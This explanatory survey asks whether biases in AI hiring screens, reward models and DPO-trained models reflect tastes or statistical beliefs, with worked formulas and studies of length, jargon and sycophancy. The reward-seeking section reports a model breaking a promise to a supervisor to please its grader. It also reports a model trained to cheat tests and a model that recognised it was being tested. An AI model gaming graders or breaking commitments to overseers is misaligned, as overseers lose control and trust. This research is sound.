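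They then added this direction to the activations while the model answered professional questions, a technique called *steering*. Adding the direction made the answers harder to read, with longer words and sentences, and subtracting it made them easier to read. The estimate also rose when users gave an occupation relevant to their question. So it behaved roughly as an expertise estimate should, but it also changed when users gave only their race, gender or income. Gemma-2-2B's estimates, for instance, were higher for White and Black users than for Hispanic and Asian ones. Adding a relevant occupation usually narrowed the differences between groups in two of the models, which is consistent with fading, but often widened them in the third, Gemma-2-9B.

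### When the criteria disagree

Suppose the screen's training data always contained one résumé signal per applicant, with a reliability of 0.5, and the groups truly averaged 60 and 50. The two formulas above are then the best possible forecasts, and the gap passes the matching test. Now the company starts supplying the average of nine work samples, with a reliability of 0.9. A correct forecast would put Robinson one point behind. But the screen learned only a fixed difference of five points, because nothing in training rewarded it for varying that difference with the evidence, so the gap fails the fading test. There may also be no estimate of quality inside the screen, apart from the score itself, that could mediate the gap.

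This effect began as an accurate inference and now acts like a taste. Fading should matter most to the company, which wants to know whether better evidence will help. A regulator who wanted to know whether the screen's scores were accurate for last year's applicants would care more about matching.

Mediation results can also conflict with a model's decisions. When Fuentes and Mueller had the same models decide whether to hire applicants for an IT job, steering toward expertise raised Gemma-2-2B's hiring rate from about 50% to 75%, and steering away from it lowered the rate to 25%. Yet hiring rates did not differ significantly between demographic groups, even though the internal signals did, so an audit of the hiring decisions would find no disparity to explain. The internal differences may have been too small to change a decision, or some other path through the network may have offset them.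 They might still matter in a closer decision, but these results don't show that they would.

### The objection that behavior can't reveal beliefs or wants

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which part of a model's behavior comes from belief. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the strongest reason to doubt it. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from what they do, but their argument applies to any agent.

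They describe an agent as a pair of a *reward function*, R, which covers everything the agent wants, and a *planner*, p, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and false beliefs. The observer knows only the *policy*, which is what the agent does in every situation, and looks for pairs that would produce it. Their first theorem is that any reward function can fit any policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always follows the policy.

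For the hiring screen, all of these pairs produce exactly the same scores:

| What the screen supposedly wants | How it acts on that |
|---|---|
| Accurate scores | Sensibly, but assuming that Robinson's group averages 50 |
| Accurate scores, less 5 points for Robinson's group | Sensibly, assuming that both groups average 60 |
| Nothing | Follows the two formulas regardless |
| To follow the two formulas | Sensibly |
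| To avoid following the two formulas | Always does what it least wants |

The last three look silly, but preferring the simplest explanation does not help rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a pair, and a program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce the silly pairs. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so an agent that competently seeks something is about as simple as one that incompetently avoids it. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible pair is probably more complex than the silly ones, because it has to record which of the agent's habits are mistakes and how large each mistake is.

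That last step is weaker than the theorem. The silly pairs can't be much simpler than the shortest program for the policy, and for all anyone knows, that program works by combining real beliefs with real wants. If so, the sensible pair is about as simple as any other. But if the pairs are nearly tied, simplicity still can't tell us which one is right.

The objection goes further than the identification problem in economics. Bohren and colleagues allow an employer's beliefs to be false, but they assume that the employer follows Phelps's formula, which fixes the rest of the planner and leaves a curve of possible explanations. Without that assumption, every taste is possible. Even the fading criterion depends on the assumption. A gap that shrinks from 5 points to 1 as evidence arrives could come from a belief, or from an employer who dislikes the group but acts on that dislike only when the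 evidence is too weak for anyone to object.

### How far extra data and assumptions help

The usual reply is that researchers never work from behavior alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists narrow down the possible explanations of behavior. With ten situations and two possible actions, behavior provides only 10 independent numbers, but describing the agent's wants, beliefs and patience takes 211, so the rest must come from elsewhere.

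A researcher who knows what an agent wants can use its choices to infer what it believes. One study assumes that professional tennis players want to win each service game, and uses their serves to infer what they believe about the effect of serving to one side or the other. Assuming that the agent's beliefs are true helps to identify its wants, provided the researcher also restricts those wants in some way, for instance by fixing the value of one option in each situation. Observing the agent in two environments that work differently enough can also identify what it wants, up to a constant.

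These methods all make strong assumptions about the planner, usually that the agent makes the best choice apart from some random variation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that watching an irrational agent in more environments need not resolve their version of the problem. Knowing how an agent departs from the standard model may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, studied agents that, as is common in people, don't discount the future at a constant rate. They proved that such an agent's behavior generally reveals too little about its preferences to determine which policy would be best for it. This result matters less for a screen that scores one résumé at a time.

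A wrong assumption may also be undetectable in the data. Rawat and Rust give the example of a reward function that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. This function always reproduces the observed behavior perfectly, but it generally isn't what the agent wants, and it can give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

The test with nine signals can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the screen has no taste and treats Robinson's group as averaging 10 points lower, but gives every signal after the first only three-eighths of the correct weight. Nine signals then count as four, and the gap falls from 5 points to 2 instead of 1. An analyst who assumes correct weighting will calculate a taste penalty of 1.25 and a believed difference of 7.5. These values fit both gaps exactly, even though the screen has no taste.

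More data can expose the error. With four signals, the analyst's solution predicts a gap of 2.75, but the real gap is 3.2. Better still, the analyst can measure the weighting directly, by raising all of an applicant's signals by ten points and seeing how far the score rises. The increase per point is the slope, and if it is the same for both groups,

gap = taste penalty + (1 − slope) × believed difference in means

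With one signal, the slope is 0.5 and the gap is 5. With nine, the slope is 0.8 and the gap is 2. Only a taste penalty of 0 and a believed difference of 10 fit both results, and these are the correct values. Separating taste from belief this way is much easier with a model that gives scores than with an employer who only says yes or no.

So the reply partly works, because data can replace an assumption about how the screen weighs evidence. But no amount of data can rule out a screen whose preferences are the opposite of what it does and that always fails to act on them. This isn't a problem for the company, because every pair in the table predicts the same score for every input, and therefore the same change in the gap if the company adds work samples. The choice between pairs matters more for predicting what the screen would do after further training, which today's scores don't determine.

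Looking inside a model might help distinguish a taste from a belief when its behavior can't. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker game in which Alice has a strong hand but Bob bets as if his were stronger. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe her cards will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his confidence is justified. A program with the first motive would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half, while a program with the second would estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it is below half.

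This only works if the variables mean what their names suggest. In Fuentes and Mueller's hiring test, steering Llama-3-8B away from "expertise" cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%, yet the applicants it rejected often scored higher on that measure than those it accepted. The direction plainly affects the decision, but it is much less clear whether it represents an applicant's expertise in that model and task.

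### Whose taste it is

A reward model adds another difficulty because it learns from people who may have tastes of their own. Suppose raters compare pairs of equally helpful answers, one in standard English and one in a dialect, and choose the standard one 60% of the time. A reward model whose scores give the standard answer a 60% chance of being chosen is exactly right about the raters. Like the employer who ranked two car salesmen by their sales, it may be accurately predicting other people's tastes.

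Whether this counts as accurate inference depends on what the reward model is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict raters' choices, the dialect has predictive value and its effect matches that value. If it is meant to predict helpfulness, the dialect has no predictive value and its effect should be zero. Developers usually say they want helpfulness but train on raters' choices, so either description of the reward model is reasonable.

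The raters may have chosen the standard version 60% of the time partly because of a belief about its quality. A rater who can't check a medical answer might take the dialect as a sign of carelessness. If raters who have the verified facts choose the standard version only 52% of the time, eight of the ten points above an even split came from that belief, and only the remaining two look like a taste.

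The developer also influences this, since it picked the raters, wrote their instructions and decided to treat their choices as a measure of helpfulness. It may know about the raters' preference and keep it because paying users share it. It may also have asked for a certain style because it likes it.

The raters and the instructions may not explain everything a reward model favors. If raters choose the standard version 60% of the time but the model's scores imply a 70% chance that they will, the extra ten percentage points come from the model. They could still reflect a false belief about the raters, formed by generalizing badly from other examples. They would count as the model's own taste only if they persisted when the model had complete evidence of what raters choose.

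### A model that infers what its grader wants

Some models appear to carry out this kind of inference about their own training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. When the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way, so an observer can't tell which is which from their behavior.

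The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, that described what various parties prefer. One copy of the model learned that the grader likes one style of code and users like another. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, their code will differ, with each copy leaning toward the style it learned the grader likes.

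The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models sometimes inferred that other parties shared it. A model that learned only about the grader's taste might adopt a style because it took that taste as evidence of what users want. This inference, which Højmark and colleagues call *belief transfer*, is another that looks like a preference.

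They applied the method to four stages of a run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. The run was for OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, while conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool that it then needed to finish the job. A copy of the late version that had learned from documents that the grader rewards finished tasks broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for a copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before learning from any documents, the late version broke its promise at a rate close to 87%, so nearly all of the change came from the copy that had learned that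 the grader rewards honesty.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose training history was known. Another organization, Redwood Research, had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks in a way that taught it to cheat on the tests. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

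The o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. The comparison between stages is more reliable than any single figure, because flaws in the documents would affect the early and late versions alike. The measure also doesn't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake, which would be a taste in the economists' sense, or as a means to something else.

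For scoring models, this work exposes a gap in the fading criterion. An LLM judge might mark down a dialect because it has inferred that its own grader dislikes it. Complete evidence that an answer is correct would not shrink the effect, so the judge would seem to have a taste, even though evidence about the grader would shrink it. A tester who finds an effect that doesn't fade should therefore ask whether the evidence addressed the belief that could be causing it.

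### How the economic tests carry over

Models are in some ways much easier to study than employers. A tester can run as many counterfactual pairs as the budget allows, at every level of the signal, and can show the same model both versions of a résumé without the first affecting its response to the second. If the model gives scores, the tester can compare people from each group who received exactly the same score, which avoids some of the problems with averages in outcome tests. A tester with the right access can also compare the finished model with the base model (the text predictor before post-training), or change the activations directly.

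A model whose post-training taught it to say that all groups are equally able will probably say so when asked, whatever produces its scores. Højmark and colleagues found that a belief could appear reliably in a model's answers to direct questions but often not appear when the model was working on a task. Stating facts in the prompt has its own problem, since a model may recognize that it is being tested. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

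| Economic test | Version for a scoring model | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence audit | Swap the marker in many otherwise identical inputs | Whether the marker matters, and at which signals | Taste, true belief and false belief can produce the same gap |
| Outcome test | Compare the later results of people with equal scores | Whether the scores are equally accurate for each group | A taste looks like a false belief, and prejudiced people may have supplied the results |
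| Asking about beliefs | Ask the model for group averages | How much of the gap the stated beliefs would explain | The model may not act on the beliefs it states |
| Telling the true averages | Put them in the prompt, or train on documents that contain them | Whether correct information changes the scores | The model may recognize a test, and training may change other things |
| Adding independent signals | Add work samples of one kind and measure the slope | How much of the gap fades | The model may ignore the samples or treat one group's as inflated |
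| None | Compare the base model with the post-trained one | Which stage of training added the effect | Either stage can add a taste or a belief |
| None | Change an internal estimate of quality | Whether the marker works through that estimate | The estimate may not mean what its label suggests |

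## How preference training turns a predictor of quality into a preference

A reward model is trained only to predict which of two responses a rater will choose. But a marker that helped with those predictions can keep affecting the score after it stops being informative, and the marker then works much like a taste.

### From comparisons to scores

Preference training starts with a set of prompts. A language model writes two responses to each, and a rater, either a person or another model, picks the better one. Developers usually build the reward model from a pre-trained language model. They replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes.

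Raters are inconsistent, so there has to be a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

P(a rater prefers a to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.4 gives the higher-scoring response a 60% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

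Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, so the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. A reward model's score for a single response therefore means little by itself, but the difference between the two scores in a counterfactual pair is meaningful.

Developers then train a language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that many groups were then struggling to reproduce the older procedure with open models. DPO trains the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, and treats the following quantity as the score of a response:

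r(response) = β · ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β controls how strongly the comparisons move the model from its starting point. If β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, their scores differ by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference means a 53% chance that a rater prefers the chosen response. A model trained with DPO is thus a reward model that also generates text, and anything the comparisons teach it to favor will show up in that text.

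### How a sound inference becomes a fixed weight

Let q be how helpful a response is, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The reward model can't observe q, but it can detect two features of the response. One is c, which reflects the content and equals q plus noise with a variance of 1. The other is s, the formality of the wording. The better responses in the training data happened to be more formal, so s also equals q plus noise, but this noise is separate and has a variance of 3. Formality is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it correlates with helpfulness in the training data but doesn't make a response more helpful.

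The best estimate of q weights each source of information by one over its variance. That gives 1 for what the model knows before reading the response (that q averages 0), 1 for c, and 1/3 for s, for a total of 7/3. So

estimate = (c + s/3) / (7/3) = 3c/7 + s/7

This is Phelps's formula with a second signal. If raters choose according to q and all the variables are normally distributed, a reward model trained on their choices will weight c and s in the same ratio of three to one. Using s is sensible here because it reduces the average squared error from 0.50 to 0.43.

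If s rises by 7 while q and c stay the same, the score goes up by 1, although the response is no more helpful. Such a large change would be rare in the training data, where s has a standard deviation of 2, but it could easily happen when developers use the scores to train another model. That model can make its answers more formal without making them better, so training it on the scores tends to break the correlation that justified the weight on s.

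| Formality and helpfulness | Error of the best estimate from c alone | Error with the learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Related as in training | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Unrelated | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Related in the opposite direction | 0.50 | 0.76 |

Becker measured a taste by what someone gives up for it, and the learned weights imply a similar trade-off. A response that is one unit more helpful than its rival leads by 3/7 of a point on average, but that lead disappears if the rival is three units more formal.

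A model that has learned a fixed weight of 1/7 on s will also keep using it when it has more evidence about the content, as the hiring screen did with its fixed five-point gap. If the model received nine independent readings of the content instead of one, the best weight on s would fall from 1/7 to 1/31.

### A theory of how preference training learns spurious features

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), an ICML paper, gives a general account of this process. In its model, each response has a list of features. Some are *causal*, meaning that they determine the response's true quality, and the rest are spurious. The score is a weighted sum of the features, so DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and the rejected response.

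They assume that raters would make the same choices if the spurious features changed and the causal ones did not. They also assume that training changes the scores only slightly, so a straight line approximates σ well. This second assumption, which they call the *local regime*, lets them solve for the weights that training would reach with unlimited data.

For one causal feature c and one spurious feature s, their solution reduces to

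weight on s = (2/β) · [E(Δc²) · E(Δs) − E(Δc·Δs) · E(Δc)] / D

where Δ is the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's, E is an average over the training pairs, and D is a positive number, E(Δc²) · E(Δs²) − E(Δc·Δs)². The two products in the brackets are the two channels in the theory:

- *Mean spurious bias.* Chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average, so E(Δs) isn't zero. This can produce a weight even if s and c are uncorrelated.
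- *Causal–spurious leakage.* The spurious feature is correlated with the causal one, so some of the weight that belongs on c ends up on s. This can happen even if chosen and rejected responses have the same amount of s on average.

Because of the minus sign, the channels can offset each other. If s rises with c and raters favor c, leakage alone gives s a negative weight.

Moya and colleagues prove that if either channel is active, the weight on s is "generically" not zero, meaning it is zero only if the two products cancel exactly. In their analysis, if the causal features behave the same way after training as before, the model's performance changes by roughly β/2 times the weight on s times the change in E(Δs). A spurious weight does no harm while the training correlations hold. When they shift in the wrong direction, the model's shortfall has two parts, an estimation error that shrinks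 as the training set grows and a shift error that doesn't. In the example above, more data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 1/7 weight more precise.

### Which assumption produces the result

Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) conclude in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, that preference training makes a model care about every feature that correlates with true value, even if no label is wrong and the data are unlimited. They assume a linear score, imperfect correlations between spurious and causal features, correct labels, unlimited data and the local regime.

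Those assumptions aren't enough. In the formality example, if the model could observe q itself, the best estimate would be q and the weight on s would be zero. The formula gives the same result. If raters choose by q, but so noisily that the chosen response is only 0.1 better on average, then it is also 0.1 more formal on average, because s is q plus noise unrelated to the choice. For two independent responses, the squared difference averages 2 in q and 4 in c, and the difference in s times the difference in either q or c averages 2.

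| What the model observes | Mean-bias product | Leakage product | Bracket for s |
|---|---|---|---|
| q itself, and s | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0 |
| c (q plus noise), and s | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two channels cancel exactly if q is observed. They don't if only c is, and the corresponding bracketed term for c is then 0.6, which again gives the three-to-one ratio.

The labels tie the averages in the formula together, so exact cancellation is not the coincidence that the theorem takes it to be. When raters choose only by features that the model observes, s can be more common among chosen responses only because those features are, and only by as much as they predict (at least when s rises linearly with them, as it does for normally distributed features). The earlier paper *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*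 (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) similarly shows that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the observed features, fitting the Bradley–Terry model recovers the true weights as data accumulate, so a feature whose true weight is zero ends up with a weight of zero.

The weight on formality therefore persists when the model cannot fully infer the quality that decides the labels. The model may have only a noisy measure of quality, or it may be unable to represent how the causal features combine. Stopping training early also leaves some weight on formality. The first training step moves each weight in proportion to its feature's average advantage, which in the example is 0.1 for both helpfulness (q) and formality (s). Formality therefore starts out with as much weight as helpfulness, and only later steps remove it.

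The practical warning still applies after this correction, because no reward model measures helpfulness fully. But the correction changes the diagnosis. More data won't remove the weight on the marker, but a model that judges quality better should rely on the marker less if it is retrained.

The experiments mostly fit this reading. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, the labels depended only on observed causal features. The weights on the spurious features rose past the predicted level and then drifted back down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Another simulation is harder to explain. Its labels also depended only on causal features, yet when the spurious features changed sign, accuracy leveled off just below chance, even with 50,000 training examples. A cap on the total size of the weights could explain some reliance on the spurious features, but it isn't clear that it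 could explain this much. The paper refers readers to its released code for the remaining settings.

Quality is clearly unobserved in their neural network experiment. The network's inputs were a scrambled mixture of ten causal features, ten spurious features, and a "shortcut". Each causal feature was a noisy reading of true quality, and the shortcut tracked quality with less noise than all ten combined. Relying on the shortcut was the right inference in training. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, the network chose the better option only about 25% of the time, and it did no better with 128,000 training pairs than with 2,000.

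In the last experiment, a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had to choose the better of two hotels for a user. Only price, distance, star rating and amenities determined a hotel's value. The descriptions also gave street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, which the researchers had calculated from that value so that the correlation was 0.99. After DPO, the model chose the better hotel in 92% of pairs like these, 74% of pairs where the extra details were unrelated to value, and 64% of pairs where the relation was reversed.

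The descriptions contained everything that mattered, but the model had to learn how price, distance and the other features combine for a particular user, while lobby size alone was nearly enough to predict the answer. The model made one pass through the data, and almost nothing in the data penalized relying on lobby size. It still learned something about the causal features, since it did no worse than chance when the relation between lobby size and the answer was reversed.

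In the discussion of the post, one commenter thought the proposed remedy, which adds pairs of equally good responses with random labels, was a bit like cheating, since it weakens the correlation by changing the dataset. The commenter also imagined raters who label responses by how good they look at a quick glance, which has a correlation of 0.8 with how good they are. The model would put nearly all its weight on looking good, because that is the best predictor of the labels. A more careful check might reach 0.95, but its mistakes would resemble those of the quick one. An author agreed that the method can't overcome the limits of the developer's best check. It addresses models that learn to favor the wrong feature from correct labels, and in the commenter's case the labels are wrong.

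### Raters who dislike the marker

A marker can also affect the labels because raters care about the marker itself, as with the raters who chose standard English over an equally helpful answer in dialect 60% of the time. If they judge helpfulness correctly, they are penalizing dialect by 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale. When the dialect answer is more helpful by 1 on that scale, they choose it 65% of the time, compared with 73% if there were no penalty. A reward model with enough data will learn the penalty, and better evidence about helpfulness won't shrink it, because the raters would still apply it.

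Such raters break the assumption that spurious features don't affect the labels. Some of the linear simulations by Moya and colleagues also break it, because the simulated raters' choices depended directly on the features described as spurious. The learned weight is then partly a correct estimate of the raters' taste.

When raters differ, the reward model may not learn their average taste. Suppose half the raters apply no penalty to nonstandard responses and the other half apply a penalty of 4. Between equally helpful responses, the first group chooses the standard one 50% of the time and the second group 98%, or 74% overall. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to these choices gives a penalty of about 1.05, although the average is 2. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows more generally that no algorithm for learning from comparisons can recover the average reward for every possible population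 of raters, even with unlimited data.

### A preference from neutral data

Training can also produce a preference that no rater had and that no feature of the individual responses seems to explain. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at first, and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit a mistake. The *sycophantic agreement rate* is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

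For OLMo 3, an open model with published training data, the rate for the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it. In about half of the DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response, and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. The large model is generally better, so nobody had to compare the responses. It is also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a user who objects.

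Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%. Swapping the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as chosen, reduced the rate to 0.6%. The texts were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which model's writing DPO pushed toward and which it pushed away from. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the log ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate.

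This may follow from the mathematics of DPO. If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, the score that best explains the labels is the logarithm of the ratio between the first model's probability of writing a response and the second's. A student that learns this score becomes more like the first model and less like the second, apparently even in situations that the data don't include. Six other training methods that contrast chosen with rejected responses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did. Training the student only to imitate the chosen responses raised it less than half as much as DPO.

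Checks by Blank and colleagues didn't support the obvious alternative explanation, that the data reward agreement in some less visible way. Shapira and colleagues had shown that a reward model can learn that agreement is good if raters tend to choose responses that share the user's view. In these data, however, an LLM judge found agreement in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Only 4% of the data were multi-turn conversations, and a search found 11 examples in which the user corrected a fact, none of them sycophantic. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, according to a method based on the model's activations, didn't reduce the effect.

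The identity of the model that wrote each response predicted its label, so the student learned the large model's tendency to give in along with its other habits. If agreement didn't help predict which response won, the student wasn't using it as evidence of quality. It wasn't copying raters' taste either, because no raters labeled this half of the data.

It is less certain whether the result is a taste. Some of the objections offered a kind of evidence, such as that an expert in the field disagreed, and a model that changes its answer for that reason may be making an inference, though a poor one. DPO may have made the student more willing to please users or more inclined to believe them, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate. The student models were also fairly small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and came from two training pipelines. In the second, Tülu 3, the original DPO data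 slightly lowered the agreement rate, but data with responses rewritten by the two Qwen models more than doubled it.

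## Reward models that favor length, format, agreement and dialect

Preference training can give too much weight to a marker such as length or formatting. But a reward model's higher score for a long or neatly formatted answer isn't necessarily wrong, because a longer answer may contain more useful information and a list may be easier to follow. The important question is how much of the preference remains when the quality of the answer stays the same, which is hard to measure because most edits that change the marker also change something else.

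### Editing the marker and nothing else

The simplest way to measure a preference for length is to compare the average scores of long and short answers, but this mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything that tends to come with it. A counterfactual pair, in which two versions of an answer differ only in length, should avoid the problem. A language model can be used to create the pair by rewriting an answer to be longer or shorter, but in practice it also tidies up other things.

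In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos only to movie reviews that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant, and the others to begin with a vowel. The first letter should make no difference to a reward model's score. But one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it was rewritten to begin with a consonant, because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

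RATE therefore compares the two rewritten versions and leaves out the original. GPT-4o tends to fix typos in both versions, so the effect of those fixes cancels out. In the experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. Comparing originals with single rewrites instead showed a false penalty on vowels that grew with the number of typos.

The method assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in either direction, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the marker is present. The first assumption may not hold for length. A model that lengthens an answer may add a useful example, and a model that shortens it may cut one, so the longer version could still be more informative after both rewrites.

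Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models of the time. They found much smaller effects of length than the simple averages had suggested, and concluded that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of those averages. This finding leaves less of a preference to explain, so it supports neither taste nor false belief as the explanation.

### Five features that people and models judge differently

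Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewriting to compare the preferences of models and people. They studied five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and echoing their language) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write an answer, add the feature, and then remove it. Three people judged each pair of rewritten versions, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference.

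On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The last column of the table shows how that disagreement changed, in percentage points, after Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the models to rely less on each feature.

| Feature | How often reward models chose the version with it | How often people did | Change in disagreement after retraining (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
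| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | A little less often than people | About 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

The size of a model's preference is weak evidence of whether it is excessive. The reward models chose the structured version nearly nine times out of ten, but so did people. The models were close to neutral on jargon, which was a problem because people disliked it. They disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. Independent choices with these averages would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the models' choices on jargon were almost no help in predicting people's.

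Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, far more often than people or the reward models did.

The gap between models and people resembles inaccurate inference because the training data linked jargon and structure to preferred answers. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the data behind all four reward models, when only one response had jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to use technical terms. The figure for structure was 65.5%. In the test pairs, GPT-4o had added the jargon to an existing answer, and people usually rejected it. A model that applies the association from training to these pairs is like the employer who knows a group's national average but is wrong about the applicants.

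Taste may still explain the preference for jargon. The people who labeled the training data may have liked jargon more than the British and American participants who judged the test pairs. If so, the reward models could be right about the labelers' tastes. Testing whether the preference fades when the models are given verified facts would help distinguish taste from statistical discrimination.

Counting choices can also make an accurate model look biased. Suppose two versions are equally good and each rater has a 54.4% chance of choosing the one with jargon. A reward model that has learned this exactly will score the jargon version 0.18 higher and so choose it in 100% of pairs, while a majority of three raters will choose it in only 57%. This could explain part of why LLM judges chose sycophantic versions more often than people did. It can't easily explain the results for length, because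 people mostly rejected the longer version and the reward models mostly chose it.

Human preference is an imperfect target for reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Agreement on length averaged 71.9%, while three people choosing at random would average 75%, or somewhat less if they sometimes answered "tie". The majority's choice in any single length pair is therefore close to random, although the overall preference for shorter answers is more reliable. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those judges were three of the researchers, because the questions required expertise. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, so a reward model that matched them perfectly would still often reward flattery.

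To retrain the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon or padding, and had GPT-4o add it to the response that people had rejected. This produced 500 to 1,000 new pairs per feature. After retraining, the models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, changed little. But the improvement is clear only for jargon and vagueness. Retraining also made the models choose structured and sycophantic answers less often, although they hadn't been choosing them more often than people did. The improvement on jargon doesn't show whether the models had favored it because of a taste or a mistaken belief, since new examples can reduce either.

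### Formatting and familiar style

The evidence on structure suggests that reward models accurately predict people's choices. It doesn't show whether people choose lists because lists help them or because they like how lists look. Reward models can also favor other markers, such as paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026).

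In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models favor the writing style of particular language models. They studied four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. For each of 4,800 responses, they measured how much more probable the text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models. The study did not compare responses that differed only in style, so a favored style may belong to a model that writes better answers. The correlations therefore don't establish that style itself affects the score, let alone whether taste or belief is responsible.

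### When a longer answer is better

*PIKA* (2025) covers 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The longest answer won 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, and length correlated with the reward at 0.31. This pattern could arise because the reward model favors length itself or because longer answers tend to be better.

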